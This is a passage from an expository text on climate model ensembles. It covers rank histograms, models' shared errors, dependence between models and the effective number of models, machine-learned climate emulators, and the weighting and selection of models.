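The left side is the models' mean squared error. The right side is the spread of the models around their average plus the squared error of that average. Unless the models are identical, the spread is positive, so the squared error of the average is smaller than the models' mean squared error.

An individual model can still be closer to the observed value than the ensemble average is. Suppose three models give 0, 2 and 7, and the observed value is 2. The average is 3, which is closer than two of the models, but the other model is exactly right. For a single quantity, it is fairly common for a model to be closer than the average. If the real climate is exchangeable with a large ensemble whose values follow a bell curve, any one model has a 35% chance of being closer to it than the average is.

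A single model beats the ensemble average less often when whole maps are compared, because it would have to be closer to the truth by chance in many places at once. How much less often depends on the number of independent patterns in which the models differ, which is smaller than the number of grid cells because neighbouring cells tend to be wrong together. The model's chance of beating the average falls to 16% with five equally important patterns and to 7% with ten. Annan and Hargreaves estimated the effective number of patterns in CMIP3 at 4.6 for surface temperature, 7.5 for rainfall and 3.4 for air pressure at sea level. The average can therefore beat most models even when the ensemble's centre is some way from the truth.

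Averaging can also understate local changes, a drawback that a comparison of errors does not reveal. If one model projects drying in a belt of land at 30° north and another projects it in a belt at 40°, their average shows half as much drying in both. Knutti and colleagues warn that real rainfall changes are very likely to be larger than the multi-model average.

### Rank histograms

Weather forecasters have long used a more direct test of the exchangeable reading. They sort the values from, say, 20 models and one observation, such as July rainfall at a particular place, by size. If the observation is another draw, it is equally likely to take any of the 21 positions. Two of those positions, the lowest and the highest, are outside the models' range, so the observation should fall outside it 2 times in 21, or about 9.5% of the time.

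One case is not enough to judge an ensemble, so researchers rank the observation among the model results at every point on the map and count how often it takes each position. A chart of these counts is called a rank histogram.

| Shape | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|
| Flat | The spread is about right |
| U-shaped | The ensemble is too narrow, and observations too often fall at or beyond its edges |
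| Domed | The ensemble is too broad, and observations cluster near the middle |
| Sloping | The models tend to be too high or too low |

Annan and Hargreaves applied the test in 2010 to CMIP3's maps of surface temperature, rainfall and sea-level pressure. The histograms were nearly flat but slightly domed, so if anything the ensemble was too broad, whereas many climate scientists had feared it was too narrow. The dome also fits the low floor that Knutti and colleagues found, since both would appear if the real climate lay nearer the middle of the ensemble than a typical model does.

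Researchers repeated the test with 28 models from CMIP's fifth phase and nine variables, including measures of cloud and radiation, and got similar results. Ensembles built from a single model did worse. They were generally too narrow, and many observations lay well outside them. These included perturbed-parameter ensembles and one made by swapping three blocks of physics between an older and a newer version of a Japanese model. Adjusting a single model therefore does not produce all the variety found among separately built models.

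The test is weaker than the number of grid cells suggests. A map may have thousands of cells, but if they vary together in five or ten patterns, they amount to only about five or ten independent observations, so an ensemble can be noticeably unreliable and still pass.

The histogram's shape can also mislead. If every model is too warm over the oceans and too cold over land, observations will pile up at both ends, and the ensemble will look too narrow when the problem is regional bias.

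### From the present climate to future change

Even a perfectly flat histogram for today's climate would not show that the ensemble is reliable for 2100. The test is partly circular, like other checks against the observed record, because models are tuned to that record.

A model's accuracy in simulating the present climate is also a poor guide to its projected warming. Knutti and colleagues compared each CMIP3 model's error in simulating recent temperatures with its projected warming by the end of the century and found almost no correlation. Over most land, the models' present temperatures at each location explained less than 20% of the differences in their projected warming there. An ensemble with the right spread in present temperatures can therefore still have the wrong spread in projected warming.

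Suppose every model omits the same cloud process, which matters only once the planet has warmed by another 2 °C. All the present-day histograms would stay flat, but the real climate of 2100 could still lie outside the ensemble.

Past changes in climate make a better test. Annan and Hargreaves report that an ensemble also passed for the Last Glacial Maximum, a far colder period about 20,000 years ago that developers had not tuned their models to match. This is encouraging, but the ensemble was too small to give a statistically significant result. Another test used regional temperature trends from 1950 to 2010, and the CMIP3 histogram was not flat.

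### Allowing for an error that all models share

Neither reading has a term for an error that all the models share. Two groups of statisticians added one in 2013, and Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2019) compare their proposals in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations from multiple climate models*.

Richard Chandler kept the idea that models scatter around something, but replaced the truth with a consensus that is itself wrong by an unknown amount Δ:

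mᵢ = T + Δ + eᵢ

If the typical size of Δ is δ, the average of N models has a typical error of √(δ² + σ²/N), which never falls below δ. Chandler suggested estimating δ from the gap between the observed climate and the consensus, then allowing δ to grow in the future. Sansom and colleagues object that a single gap is very little evidence for estimating δ.

Jonathan Rougier, Michael Goldstein and Leanna House loosened the exchangeable reading. They treat the models as exchangeable with one another and the real climate as "coexchangeable" with them, meaning that it is related to every model in the same way without being treated as one of them. In the simplest form, the real climate still scatters around the models' centre, but with a standard deviation of κσ instead of σ. κ is at least 1, and setting it to 1 restores the exchangeable reading. They suggested 1.2 for surface temperature.

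| Typical error, in units of σ | Truth-centred | Exchangeable | Coexchangeable, κ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.56 |
| Average of 20 models | 0.22 | 1.02 | 1.22 |
| Average of unlimited models | 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Correlation between two models' errors | 0 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The two proposals give identical results when the distributions are bell-shaped and the prior assumptions match, even though Chandler derives the models from reality and Rougier's team does the reverse.

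Statisticians have to choose κ by judgement, because no data exist on how far the future climate will lie from the models' centre. Present-day tests would point to a value below 1, since the real climate seems to lie closer to the centre than a typical model does. Statisticians nevertheless choose 1 or more, because they expect some processes to be missing from every model. The extra width represents a belief about unseen errors, and a different expert could reasonably choose a different value.

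Researchers also have to decide which models to treat as exchangeable. Sansom and colleagues used 13 of the more than 40 models in CMIP's fifth phase, at most one from each centre, and picked those with the fewest components in common. Rougier's team had instead chosen the models most similar to a model they knew well.

Harris and Sriver (2024), in *Quantifying uncertainty in climate projections with conformal ensembles*, estimate uncertainty without assuming that models are exchangeable with reality. They train a statistical method to predict the observed climate from the ensemble, then measure its errors on months left out of the training. For future projections, they use a range wide enough to have covered, say, 90% of those errors. With 200 months held out, the coverage should be within half a percentage point of the target.

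That guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable over time, so that the gap between prediction and reality behaves in 2090 as it does now. Harris and Sriver tested the method by treating each climate model in turn as reality, and it generally gave better ranges than the spread of the models. But the model standing in for reality may share errors with the others, such as a missing cloud process, and the test would not detect them.

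### The case against probabilities

Some critics think no adjustment of this kind can work. According to Knutti and colleagues, David Stainforth and others argued in 2007 that scientists cannot weight climate models, derive meaningful probabilities from them or even define the space of plausible models. They reasoned that every model is inadequate in some known way, so strictly speaking each deserves a weight of about zero.

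Knutti and colleagues concede that this may be strictly true, but reply that scientists already weight models in practice, because retiring an old model gives it a weight of zero. They think the problem lies more in how people communicate and interpret the probabilities than in calculating them. The argument about retired models is a fair defence of choosing between models, but it does not show that the resulting weights are probabilities.

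Another objection is that a sample needs a population. In a perturbed-parameter ensemble the population is clear, because each parameter is a number within some range. The philosopher Wendy Parker has argued that the equivalent for model structures would be every algorithm that could run on today's computers, and that nobody knows how to sample from that systematically.

*Multi-model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020) considers two ways to define the population that an ensemble samples. The first is all combinations of existing modules and parameterisations, from which a program could in principle draw automatically. The second is the expert judgements of modelling teams, since each model embodies the judgements of the team that built it.

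The second definition is close to what Annan and Hargreaves mean by the exchangeable reading. Under this definition, if 80% of models warm by more than 3 °C, that figure summarises what modelling teams consider their best representations of the climate. It will be a good probability if the teams' disagreements are about as large as their errors. But each group usually submits its single best model, and none is asked to represent the extremes, so unlikely but plausible outcomes may be missing altogether.

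Differences in which models run each scenario can also distort an ensemble's spread. In CMIP3, two lower-emission scenarios appeared to have a wider range of warming in 2100 than a high-emission one because fewer models had run the high scenario. Among models that had run all three, the spread for the lower scenarios was much smaller.

In 2022 the philosopher Corey Dethier replied to arguments of this type by pointing out that statisticians often work with data that nobody drew at random from a population. They need a statistical model that correctly describes how the data relate to the quantity they want to estimate. An ensemble is like a sample whenever such a statistical model holds, which researchers have to establish case by case. On this view, the exchangeable reading could be acceptable for today's average temperature but not for extreme rainfall in 2100. Dethier's reply removes the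 objection in principle, but the statistical model is hardest to check for long-term projections, where people most want the probabilities.

Roman Frigg and colleagues made a different argument in 2014, about small structural errors in nonlinear models. They used a simple equation for a fish population. In a version of their example, x is the population as a share of its maximum, and u = 4x(1 − x). The model takes u as the next value of x, but the true next value is u − 0.02u(1 − u), which differs from u by at most 0.005.

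If the model and reality both start at x = 0.2, then after seven steps the model is at 0.11 and reality is at 0.37. An ensemble of slightly different starting values does not help. If they all lie within 0.0001 of 0.2, the model takes them all to between about 0.10 and 0.12. A forecaster who read this ensemble as a probability distribution would be almost certain of the wrong answer.

The example proves that a tiny structural error can ruin a probability forecast, but not that this happens in climate projections, which concern averages over decades rather than the system's state at a given moment. Conservation of energy also limits how much global temperature can vary. The argument is probably stronger for regional features such as the paths of storms, where no comparable constraint applies.

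### Lower bounds, possibilities and storylines

Critics who reject probabilities from an ensemble can still make the more modest claim that its range is a lower bound on the uncertainty. On this view, scientists should take every outcome within the range seriously and expect that outcomes outside it are possible. Tebaldi and Knutti give the example of climate sensitivity, which ran from about 2.0 to 4.5 °C in the complex models of the time. Several studies that used observations and simpler models found a substantial probability of higher values, perhaps 6 °C or more.

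The ensemble's range is a lower bound on the uncertainty only if no other evidence excludes any of the models. The ECS of CanESM5, for example, is far above the IPCC's likely range. If observations and evidence from past climates make such a high value very improbable, the ensemble's range is wider than the remaining uncertainty, at least at the high end.

Joel Katzav and colleagues argued in 2021 that the theory and evidence available in climate science basically rule out probability distributions as a description of what is known about future climate. They prefer to treat projections as possibilities, so that a model result shows only that an outcome is compatible with current knowledge, however many models agree on it. This avoids false precision, but someone still has to judge whether a model is realistic enough for its result to count as a real possibility. A list of possibilities also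 gives limited help to an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall, because a higher wall would always protect against some further possibility.

Storylines go further and do not try to cover the whole range. A storyline is a physically consistent account of how events could unfold, with no probability attached. For European winters, researchers might combine a given level of global warming with a strong or weak shift in the Atlantic storm track, and work out the rainfall that would follow from each. Storylines preserve the links between changes that occur together, such as stronger winds and heavier rain, which averaging across models would blur. A water company can test its reservoirs against each storyline, but to decide how much to spend on preparing for the worst one, it needs at least a rough estimate of how likely that one is.

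## How dependence between models is defined and measured

Model dependence is the similarity between models that comes from shared ideas, data and code, as opposed to similarity that arises because both models are right. CMIP model developers read the same papers, test against the same observations, borrow each other's parameterisations and sometimes adopt a whole ocean or atmosphere component. Their models are therefore not fully independent estimates of the real climate, although they vary more than repeated runs of one model. Thirty runs of one model would produce nearly the same climate each time and would not count as 30 separate estimates.

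### Agreement for good and bad reasons

Every group is trying to simulate the same planet, so good models ought to resemble each other. Abramowitz and colleagues argue, for example, that models should not count as dependent just because they solve the same equations of fluid motion, since the evidence for those equations is so strong. They would look for dependence only where observations constrain a process poorly, or where every model has to approximate, as with clouds smaller than a grid cell. If two groups use the same formula for cumulus clouds, they may well make the same mistake.

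This rule is hard to apply because researchers mostly see a formula's effect through the climate the whole model produces. Two very different formulas can give the same climate if the rest of the model is insensitive to the process they represent, and compensating errors can make a poor formula look accurate. Researchers also have no agreed scale for how different two formulas should be to count as independent.

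How dependent models appear also varies with the quantity being compared. The three American model versions that are identical apart from their rain formula simulate nearly identical present-day temperatures, but their cloud feedbacks differ sharply.

### A definition based on prediction

Annan and Hargreaves propose a definition from probability theory. A and B are independent given S if

P(A | B, S) = P(A | S)

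In other words, someone who already knows S cannot predict A any better by learning B. Choosing S is the difficult part. If S is the real climate, the definition leads back to the truth-centred reading, which the models' correlated errors contradict. Annan and Hargreaves instead let S be the ensemble with the models' names removed.

Two models are independent if seeing output from one doesn't change what a researcher would predict about the other's output. For example, a researcher with temperature maps from 24 unnamed models, and no special knowledge of them, would give each map a 1/24 probability of coming from MIROC, a Japanese model. A colleague then supplies a map from MRI, another Japanese model with some common origins. If the researcher now favours the maps that look like MRI's, the two models are dependent.

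Annan and Hargreaves tried this on 25 CMIP3 simulations, which included nine pairs of models from the same institute. For each pair, they ranked the other 24 simulations by their distance from one member and gave them probabilities in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The other member received a typical probability of 0.09, averaged over maps of temperature, rainfall and pressure, compared with 0.04 for a random guess. A probability of 0.09 corresponds to being about the third closest of the 24.

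Models from the same institute are therefore related but far from identical. In most pairs, the average of the whole ensemble predicted a model slightly better than the other model from its institute did. Combining the two, with 60% weight on the ensemble average and 40% on the other model, gave an error about 10% smaller than using the ensemble average alone.

This definition specifies when two models are fully independent, which a measure of similarity cannot do by itself. But the result depends on what the researcher knows. A researcher who does not know that two models share code may judge them independent, a consequence Annan and Hargreaves accept. The calculation also leaves out the real climate, so an error common to all 25 simulations would not affect the result.

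### Tracing ancestry

One way to measure dependence is to trace where each model's code came from. In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (2023), Kuma and two colleagues used the published literature to reconstruct the history of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP's third, fifth or sixth phase. They grouped the models into 12 main families by their atmospheric physics. Stanley explains in *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models* (2023) that they chose atmospheric physics because the treatment of clouds probably contributes most to the uncertainty in climate sensitivity.

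CMIP has become more concentrated in a few model families. The three largest made up 52% of CMIP5 and about 70% of CMIP6, according to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, a Canadian climate service, in its 2024 brief on Kuma's study. The table compares the climate sensitivity of four families with the CMIP6 average.

| Family | Models | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Community Climate Model (American) | 17 | Widely spread around the average |
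| European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts | 14 | Widely spread around the average |
| Hadley Centre (British) | 6 | Above average, with very similar cloud feedbacks |
| UCLA (American) | 5 | Below average |

Kuma's team then gave every family the same total weight and divided it equally among the members. This lowered the average sensitivity of CMIP6 by about 0.25 °C and hardly changed that of CMIP5, which narrowed the gap between the two phases. The team also tried splitting the weight at each branch of the tree. If a model has two descendants, B and C, and C has two of its own, D and E, then D and E each get half as much weight as B. The results were nearly the same.

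The brief attributes CMIP6's higher average sensitivity mainly to the six Hadley models and a similar number from the Community Climate Model family. Part of the apparent rise in sensitivity between phases therefore came from groups submitting a different mix of models. The lower average is not necessarily more accurate, since a family may have grown large because its code was good.

Julien Boé, in *Interdependency in Multimodel Climate Projections* (2018), counted the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea-ice components that models shared and compared the models' results. Abramowitz and colleagues report that, in this study, sharing even one identical component brought two models' results measurably closer, both globally and regionally. No component appeared to matter more than the others, which suggests that a model genealogy based only on atmospheric physics will miss some of the dependence.

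Boé used version numbers to decide whether two components were identical. He treated versions 4 and 4.5 of an American land model as the same component, but would have treated a version 5 as different. Modelling centres number their versions in different ways, so a small revision at one centre may get a new number while a major rewrite at another does not. Comparing the source code could resolve such cases, but the code is often unavailable.

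Family boundaries also involve judgement. Kuma's team counted the two largest families in the table separately, although they descend from common ancestors and split in the 1980s. Counted together, they would form one family of 31 models.

Shared ancestry can also exaggerate the dependence between models, because each group tunes the components it borrows. Climate sensitivity varies widely even within the two largest families of related models. In an extreme case, CESM2 and NorESM2 have similar atmosphere components but very different sensitivities.

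### Comparing output

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing code histories by comparing what the models produce. A common measure is the root-mean-square distance between two maps:

d(i, j) = √( mean over the map of (mᵢ − mⱼ)² )

Here mᵢ and mⱼ are the values that models i and j give for the same place. For surface temperature, two randomly chosen CMIP3 models are about 3 °C apart on this measure.

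Masson and Knutti in 2011, and Knutti and two co-authors in 2013, built family trees of models from the patterns of temperature and rainfall in their control runs. They used hierarchical clustering, which typically joins the two most similar models, then the next most similar models or groups, until all the models belong to one tree. Models with shared components tended to end up close together, which is good evidence that common code noticeably affects the simulated climate.

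Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread*, also defined model families by their output. Climate sensitivities in CMIP6 form two clusters, and the team found that the growing presence of model families had strengthened the higher one. This agrees with Kuma's result, which used code histories instead of output to identify families.

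The distance between two models' outputs cannot by itself show why the models are similar. Suppose the observed temperature at some place is 10 °C. Two models that give 9.7 and 10.3 °C are 0.6 °C apart, and so are two that give 12.7 and 13.3 °C. The first two are close together because both are nearly right, while the other two share a large error. A method that penalises closeness would penalise both pairs equally.

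Separately developed models can also simulate the same climate through different mechanisms. In the CMIP3 data, Annan and Hargreaves found that a model from the French centre CNRM and one from the American laboratory GFDL produced unusually similar temperature maps, despite having no obvious common history. They would not reduce the weight of either model, because the resemblance may reflect something real about the climate. A measure based on the distance between model outputs would class the pair as dependent. Including more variables makes such coincidences less likely, but also brings in more processes that observations already constrain well.

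One response is to compare the models' errors. The models at 9.7 and 10.3 °C have errors of opposite sign, whereas those at 12.7 and 13.3 °C are both too warm. But if the exchangeable reading is right, errors measured against observations correlate at 0.5 even between unrelated models, so only a correlation above 0.5 suggests shared ancestry.

Huang, Hammerling and colleagues (2020), in *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5*, avoid that baseline by measuring each model's departure from a consensus of the models. They estimate a matrix that records how strongly each pair of models' departures vary together. They expect some correlation even between models from groups that have never collaborated, because all the groups use similar physical assumptions and numerical methods.

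For 2070–2100, their method projects a temperature about 0.8 °C below the simple average of the models in central North America and about 0.5 °C above it in East Asia. These differences are small compared with the 90% intervals, which are 3 to 6 °C wide. The method also adjusts for the gap between models and observations, so the differences do not come from dependence alone.

### The effective number of models

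Researchers often summarise dependence as an effective number of models, the number of independent models that would carry the same information as the ensemble. Write each model's result as the centre of the distribution that models come from, μ, plus a departure:

mᵢ = μ + dᵢ

Suppose the departures all have variance σ² and correlate at ρ on average. The variance of the ensemble average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N²:

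[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

The average of n independent models would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 30 models and a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.3, the effective number of independent models, n, is 30/9.7, or about 3.1. Another 30 models with the same correlation would raise n only to 3.2. Because n cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3, adding still more such models would add almost no information about where the centre of the distribution is.

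The formula describes an equally weighted average, so a large family of related models can lower the effective number of models, n. Suppose an ensemble contains 20 copies of one model and 10 unrelated models. The average correlation is 0.44 and n is 2.2, because the copied model dominates the ensemble average. If each copy gets a twentieth of the weight of an unrelated model, n rises to 11.

ρ is hard to estimate because nobody can observe μ. If researchers measure departures from the observed climate instead, their estimate includes the baseline correlation of 0.5, and 30 unrelated models count as fewer than two. Departures from the ensemble's own average do not work either, because they always add up to zero. For 30 models with equal variances, this makes the average correlation −1/29, and the formula then divides by zero. Researchers therefore need outside information, such as the models'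 ancestry, or a statistical assumption about μ.

This helps explain why published estimates for CMIP differ so much. Pennell and Reichler estimated in 2011 that CMIP3 contained about eight effectively independent models. The excess error that Knutti and colleagues found in their 22-model average implies between 2.4 and 5.5.

Annan and Hargreaves doubt that calculations like Pennell and Reichler's have a sound theoretical basis. In their illustration, they start with 15 independent models and add a near-duplicate of eight of them. They measure effective size as 1/Σwᵢ², where the weights wᵢ sum to 1, and find that it falls only from 15 to 14.6.

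The low estimates reflect errors that all the models share. The estimate of 14.6 excludes those errors and reflects only the extra similarity between closely related models. The low estimates are more relevant for judging how far the ensemble average may be from the truth, while the higher one is more useful for deciding whether a few institutes have too much influence on that average.

### What machine-learned models inherit

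Some newer climate models learn from data how the atmosphere changes from one moment to the next, instead of using hand-written parameterisations. Their code may share little with that of older models, so a genealogy of code could make them look independent, but they can inherit a great deal from their training data.

An emulator, a fast model trained to reproduce the results of slower ones, adds the least evidence. Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026) point out in *ClimateBench v2.0* that an emulator can only interpolate within the behaviour of its parent model, so it cannot correct the parent's biases or go beyond the range of climates the parent simulated.

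An emulator trained on many parent models has the same limit. *GCMagicc v1* (Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2026) describes an emulator trained on 32 CMIP6 models and on ERA5, a reanalysis that reconstructs past weather from observations. During training, the emulator receives a label for each model so that it can learn that model's biases. A separate simple climate model supplies the global warming, which the team aligned with the IPCC's assessed range. The emulator is useful for studying droughts because it can quickly generate many possible futures in which temperature, rainfall and wind are consistent with one another. But a thousand of its runs would provide no new evidence about climate sensitivity, and Meinshausen and colleagues describe it as a complement to Earth system models.

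Dependence is harder to assess for models trained only on reanalysis, not on CMIP output. The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) currently compares such models, which participants train on ERA5 data for 1979–2014. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) describes eight submissions from six groups. As in AMIP, the models simulate only the atmosphere. They reproduced ERA5's climate patterns more closely than a conventional CMIP6 model did.

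Because the models all learned from the same record, their agreement about that period is weak evidence that they are correct. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) also warns that a model can reproduce its training record without being physically consistent. When the groups ran their models with a much warmer sea surface than any in the training data, the results disagreed strongly. The record evidently does not determine the response to warming, so the response each model predicts depends on its design. The models' errors are therefore not identical, but the true response may still lie outside the range of their results.

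AIMIP also already contains near-duplicates. NeuralGCM-HRD is the same model as NeuralGCM, with its output converted to a finer grid. For this reason, *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) leaves out NeuralGCM when it compares five learned models with five conventional ones.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces the ERA5 reanalysis by repeatedly correcting its own weather model with observations. Where observations are sparse, ERA5 relies more on that model's parameterisations. Earlier versions of the model gave rise to the second-largest family in Kuma's tree, so a network trained on ERA5 may learn some of the same errors as that family without sharing any of its code.

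Conventional models calculate small-scale processes separately in each vertical column of air. Watson-Parris and colleagues note that hybrids such as NeuralGCM, which combine a conventional dynamical core with learned components, also do this. Fully data-driven models do not have to. If treating columns separately causes an error common to conventional models, a fully data-driven model might avoid it, though it might also fail in ways that no conventional model does.

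Watson-Parris and colleagues propose two tests that could help to evaluate learned climate models. One withholds all observations after 2015 from training. The other is a perfect-model test, in which a learned model is given only the historical part of a conventional model's simulation and has to predict the rest. If it succeeded for conventional models with both high and low sensitivities, that would be good evidence that it can learn how a climate responds to forcing from a historical record alone. Its projection from real observations would then deserve some weight of its own.

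The AIMIP simulations cannot provide such a projection. The organisers left out carbon dioxide because they feared the models would overfit to it, and the sea temperatures supplied as input already contain most of the warming. Therefore, none of the eight submissions gives an independent estimate of climate sensitivity.

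## Weighting and selecting models

When averaging an ensemble, researchers can give less weight to models that nearly duplicate others or simulate today's climate badly, or leave them out. Discounting a near-copy requires only a way to measure similarity, but discounting a poor model also requires a reason to believe that its errors today make its projection for 2100 less trustworthy.

### From distances to weights

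*Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments* (Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti, 2017) develops a weighting scheme for the fourth US National Climate Assessment. The assessment team needed a single set of weights that would work for many different quantities and be simple enough to explain to the public. The results were meant to change as little as possible if someone submitted the same model twice or added a poor one.

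The scheme first compares CMIP5 models on 12 quantities over the contiguous United States and most of Canada. Seven are seasonal averages, such as temperature, rainfall and outgoing radiation, and five are extremes, such as the coldest night and the wettest five days. For each quantity, it calculates the root-mean-square distance between every pair of models, and between each model and the observations. It divides these distances by the average distance between models, so that the choice of units does not matter, and adds up the 12 results. Below, δ is this total distance, in units of the distance between the observations and the best model.

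A similarity score then converts the distance between models i and j into a number between 0 and 1:

S(δᵢⱼ) = exp(−(δᵢⱼ/Du)²)

Identical models score 1 and very different ones score almost 0. Du, the radius of similarity, sets how close two models must be to count as near-copies. Adding up a model's scores with all the others gives its effective repetition, roughly the number of times it appears in the ensemble:

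Rᵢ = 1 + Σ S(δᵢⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

The independence weight is 1/Rᵢ. The skill weight has the same form as the similarity score, but uses the model's distance from the observations and a second radius, Dq:

skill weight = exp(−(δᵢ,obs/Dq)²)

The final weight is the product of the independence and skill weights, rescaled so that all the final weights add up to 1.

Suppose two near-identical models, 0.1 apart, both project 5 °C of warming, and a third model, 1 away from each, projects 3 °C. The plain average is 4.33 °C. With Du = 0.48, the similarity score is 0.958 between the first two models and 0.013 between either of them and the third. Each of the first two therefore has an effective repetition of 1.97 and a weight of 0.51, while the third has a repetition of 1.03 and a weight of 0.97. If all three are equally skilful, the weighted average is 4.02 °C, close to the 4 °C average of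 one model at 5 °C and one at 3 °C.

Now suppose the twins are at a distance of 1 from the observations, as close as the best model, and the third model is at 1.3. With Dq = 0.8, the third model's skill weight is a third of the twins'. The average rises to 4.51 °C, above the unweighted figure, because the skill weights more than offset the correction for duplication.

Although this scheme is based on similarity of output, it largely avoids penalising good models for agreeing. Two unrelated models that are each at a distance of 1 from the observations are about 1 apart if their errors correlate at 0.5, as the exchangeable reading implies. Their similarity score is then only 0.013.

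### Choosing the radii

Sanderson and colleagues chose the radius Du by looking at models whose history they knew. HadCM3 and INM-CM4 have no obvious duplicates in the archive, so their independence weights should be close to 1. If a centre submitted n close variants of a model, each variant should get a weight of about 1/n. A radius of 0.48 nearly met both targets.

To choose Dq, they first looked for the value that made the weighted average match the observations best. This was about 0.4, which is strong weighting. Because a better match with the present does not guarantee a better projection, they also ran a perfect-model test, in which researchers treat one model as if it were reality. They use its simulation of the past as the observations, weight the other models by how well they match it, and compare the weighted projection with the future that the chosen model simulated. They then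 repeat this with each model in turn.

Models closely related to the one standing in for reality would make this test too easy, because they would get high weights and then predict its future well. The test therefore excluded any model closer to that stand-in than the best model is to the real observations.

Skill weighting modestly reduced the error in projected temperature and rainfall change at the end of the century. At the best setting, a Dq of about 0.7, the error was 9 to 10% smaller than with a simple average. The team also checked the range of the projections. If the weighted range is right, the stand-in's future should fall below the 10th percentile or above the 90th in 20% of places. It did so more often when Dq was below about 0.8, which means the weights had made the range too narrow. The team chose 0.8, accepting a slightly less accurate average to reduce the risk of overconfidence.

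The table shows some of the resulting weights. The skill weights are scaled to average 1 across the 41 models.

| Model | Independence | Skill | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GISS-E2, four versions | 0.37–0.38 | 0.69–0.97 | 0.26–0.37 |
| MPI-ESM, three versions | 0.35–0.38 | 1.37–1.54 | 0.49–0.56 |
| MIROC-ESM, two versions | 0.54 | 0.28–0.32 | 0.15–0.17 |
| HadCM3 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| INM-CM4 | 0.95 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
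| CESM1-CAM5 | 0.72 | 1.80 | 1.30 |

The independence weights of the three MPI versions add up to 1.09, so together they count as about one model. The four GISS versions still count as one and a half. CESM1-CAM5, the most skilful model, has almost nine times the weight of MIROC-ESM.

### How much weighting changes a projection

With these weights, projected global warming by 2080–2100 under a high-emission scenario falls only from 3.9 to 3.7 °C, partly because the weighting is mild, with 90% of the weight spread over 80% of the models. The skilful models in CMIP5 also tend to have the most near-copies, so the two kinds of weight partly cancel. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the unweighted ensemble already gives skilful models somewhat more influence. They warn that a later ensemble might instead contain many copies of a poor model.

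Strengthening the skill weighting first lowers the projected warming and then raises it. At Dq = 0.4, the projection is 3.45 °C. At 0.1, two models receive 90% of the weight and the projection is 4.1 °C, higher than with no weighting. A researcher who reported only one of these settings could give the impression that observations support more or less warming, depending on which one they chose.

The effect of weighting also depends on which quantities researchers use to measure skill. Weights based on all 12 quantities hardly changed the projected annual rainfall over North America, while weights based on rainfall alone produced a clear increase in rainfall across the northern United States and more drying along the west coast. The rainfall-based weights may improve the projection, since skill at simulating rainfall seems relevant to projecting it. But a model's skill on a single quantity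 over North America is a poor guide to its skill on that quantity worldwide, whereas the correlation between regional and global skill is 0.89 for all 12 combined. Weights based on one quantity therefore depend heavily on the region a researcher chooses.

*Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance* (Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar method to CMIP6. Its measure of similarity correctly grouped models with a known common ancestry. Under a high-emission scenario, weighting lowered the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1 to 3.7 °C, because several models that project a lot of warming had performed poorly against observations. The likely range, meant to have a 66% chance of containing the real value, became 3.1 to 4.6 °C, 13% narrower than without weights.

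A different test can have the opposite effect. In 2023 a team that included Lukas Brunner filtered CMIP6 models by how well they represented the main processes behind the European climate. This removed more of the models with low global warming and raised the lower part of the projected range. Recent warming trends and European weather processes are both reasonable tests, but they favour different models.

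### Choosing a subset

Selection is an extreme form of weighting in which each model gets a weight of 0 or 1. It is often necessary in practice. A group that wants detailed regional projections has to feed each global model's output into a finer regional model, and may be able to do this for only a handful of them.

Simply choosing the models that best match observations can fail. Herger, Abramowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Selecting a climate model subset to optimise key ensemble properties*, compared three ways of choosing from 81 CMIP5 runs from 38 models at 21 institutes: choosing runs at random, choosing those with the smallest individual errors, and searching for the set whose average had the smallest error. They measured error against maps of average land temperature and rainfall for 1956–2013.

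Choosing the best individual runs sometimes gave a worse average than choosing at random. For temperature, the error of the average grew as the subset went from one run to four. Several of the top runs came from the same model, MPI-ESM, so they had the same regional errors and averaging could not cancel them.

Suppose one model is 1.0 °C too warm at some place, a second is 1.1 °C too warm and a third is 1.5 °C too cold. The average of the two best models is 1.05 °C too warm, while the average of the best and the worst is only 0.25 °C too cold, because their errors partly cancel.

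Finding the best combination is hard because there are about 2 × 10²³ ways to choose 40 runs from 81. Herger and colleagues used an optimisation program that finds the best set without trying every combination. As the subset grew, its error fell quickly to a minimum, then rose again because the program had to include worse and more closely related runs. According to Katzenberger and colleagues, studies of optimised subsets have found errors roughly 10 to 20% smaller than the full ensemble's for air temperature and about 12% smaller for rainfall.

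Improving the match to one quantity may worsen the match to others. A later study led by Herger looked at future rainfall in Australia. *How climate projections change with different model subsets*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, reports that optimising the ensemble for a single variable made estimates of other variables worse and the uncertainty range too narrow. Optimising for several variables separately and then merging the results improved performance and the range.

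A simpler rule is to take one model from each institute. This needs no observations, but it doesn't exclude related models from different institutes, such as CESM and NorESM. ClimSIPS, a selection method that Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues published in 2023, lets the user decide how much independence, performance and a wide spread of projections should each count, then looks for the subset of models that best fits those priorities. An engineer testing a dam against the full range of plausible rainfall would give spread a high priority, while someone who needed a single central estimate might not.

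### The case for equal weights

Most studies still give every model the same weight, a practice that critics call model democracy. In 2010 Andreas Weigel and colleagues defended it, using a simple statistical model to show that the right weights would improve a projection but the wrong ones could harm it more than the right ones would help. The risk is greatest when internal variability is large compared with the differences between models, because a model can then match the observed record by chance.

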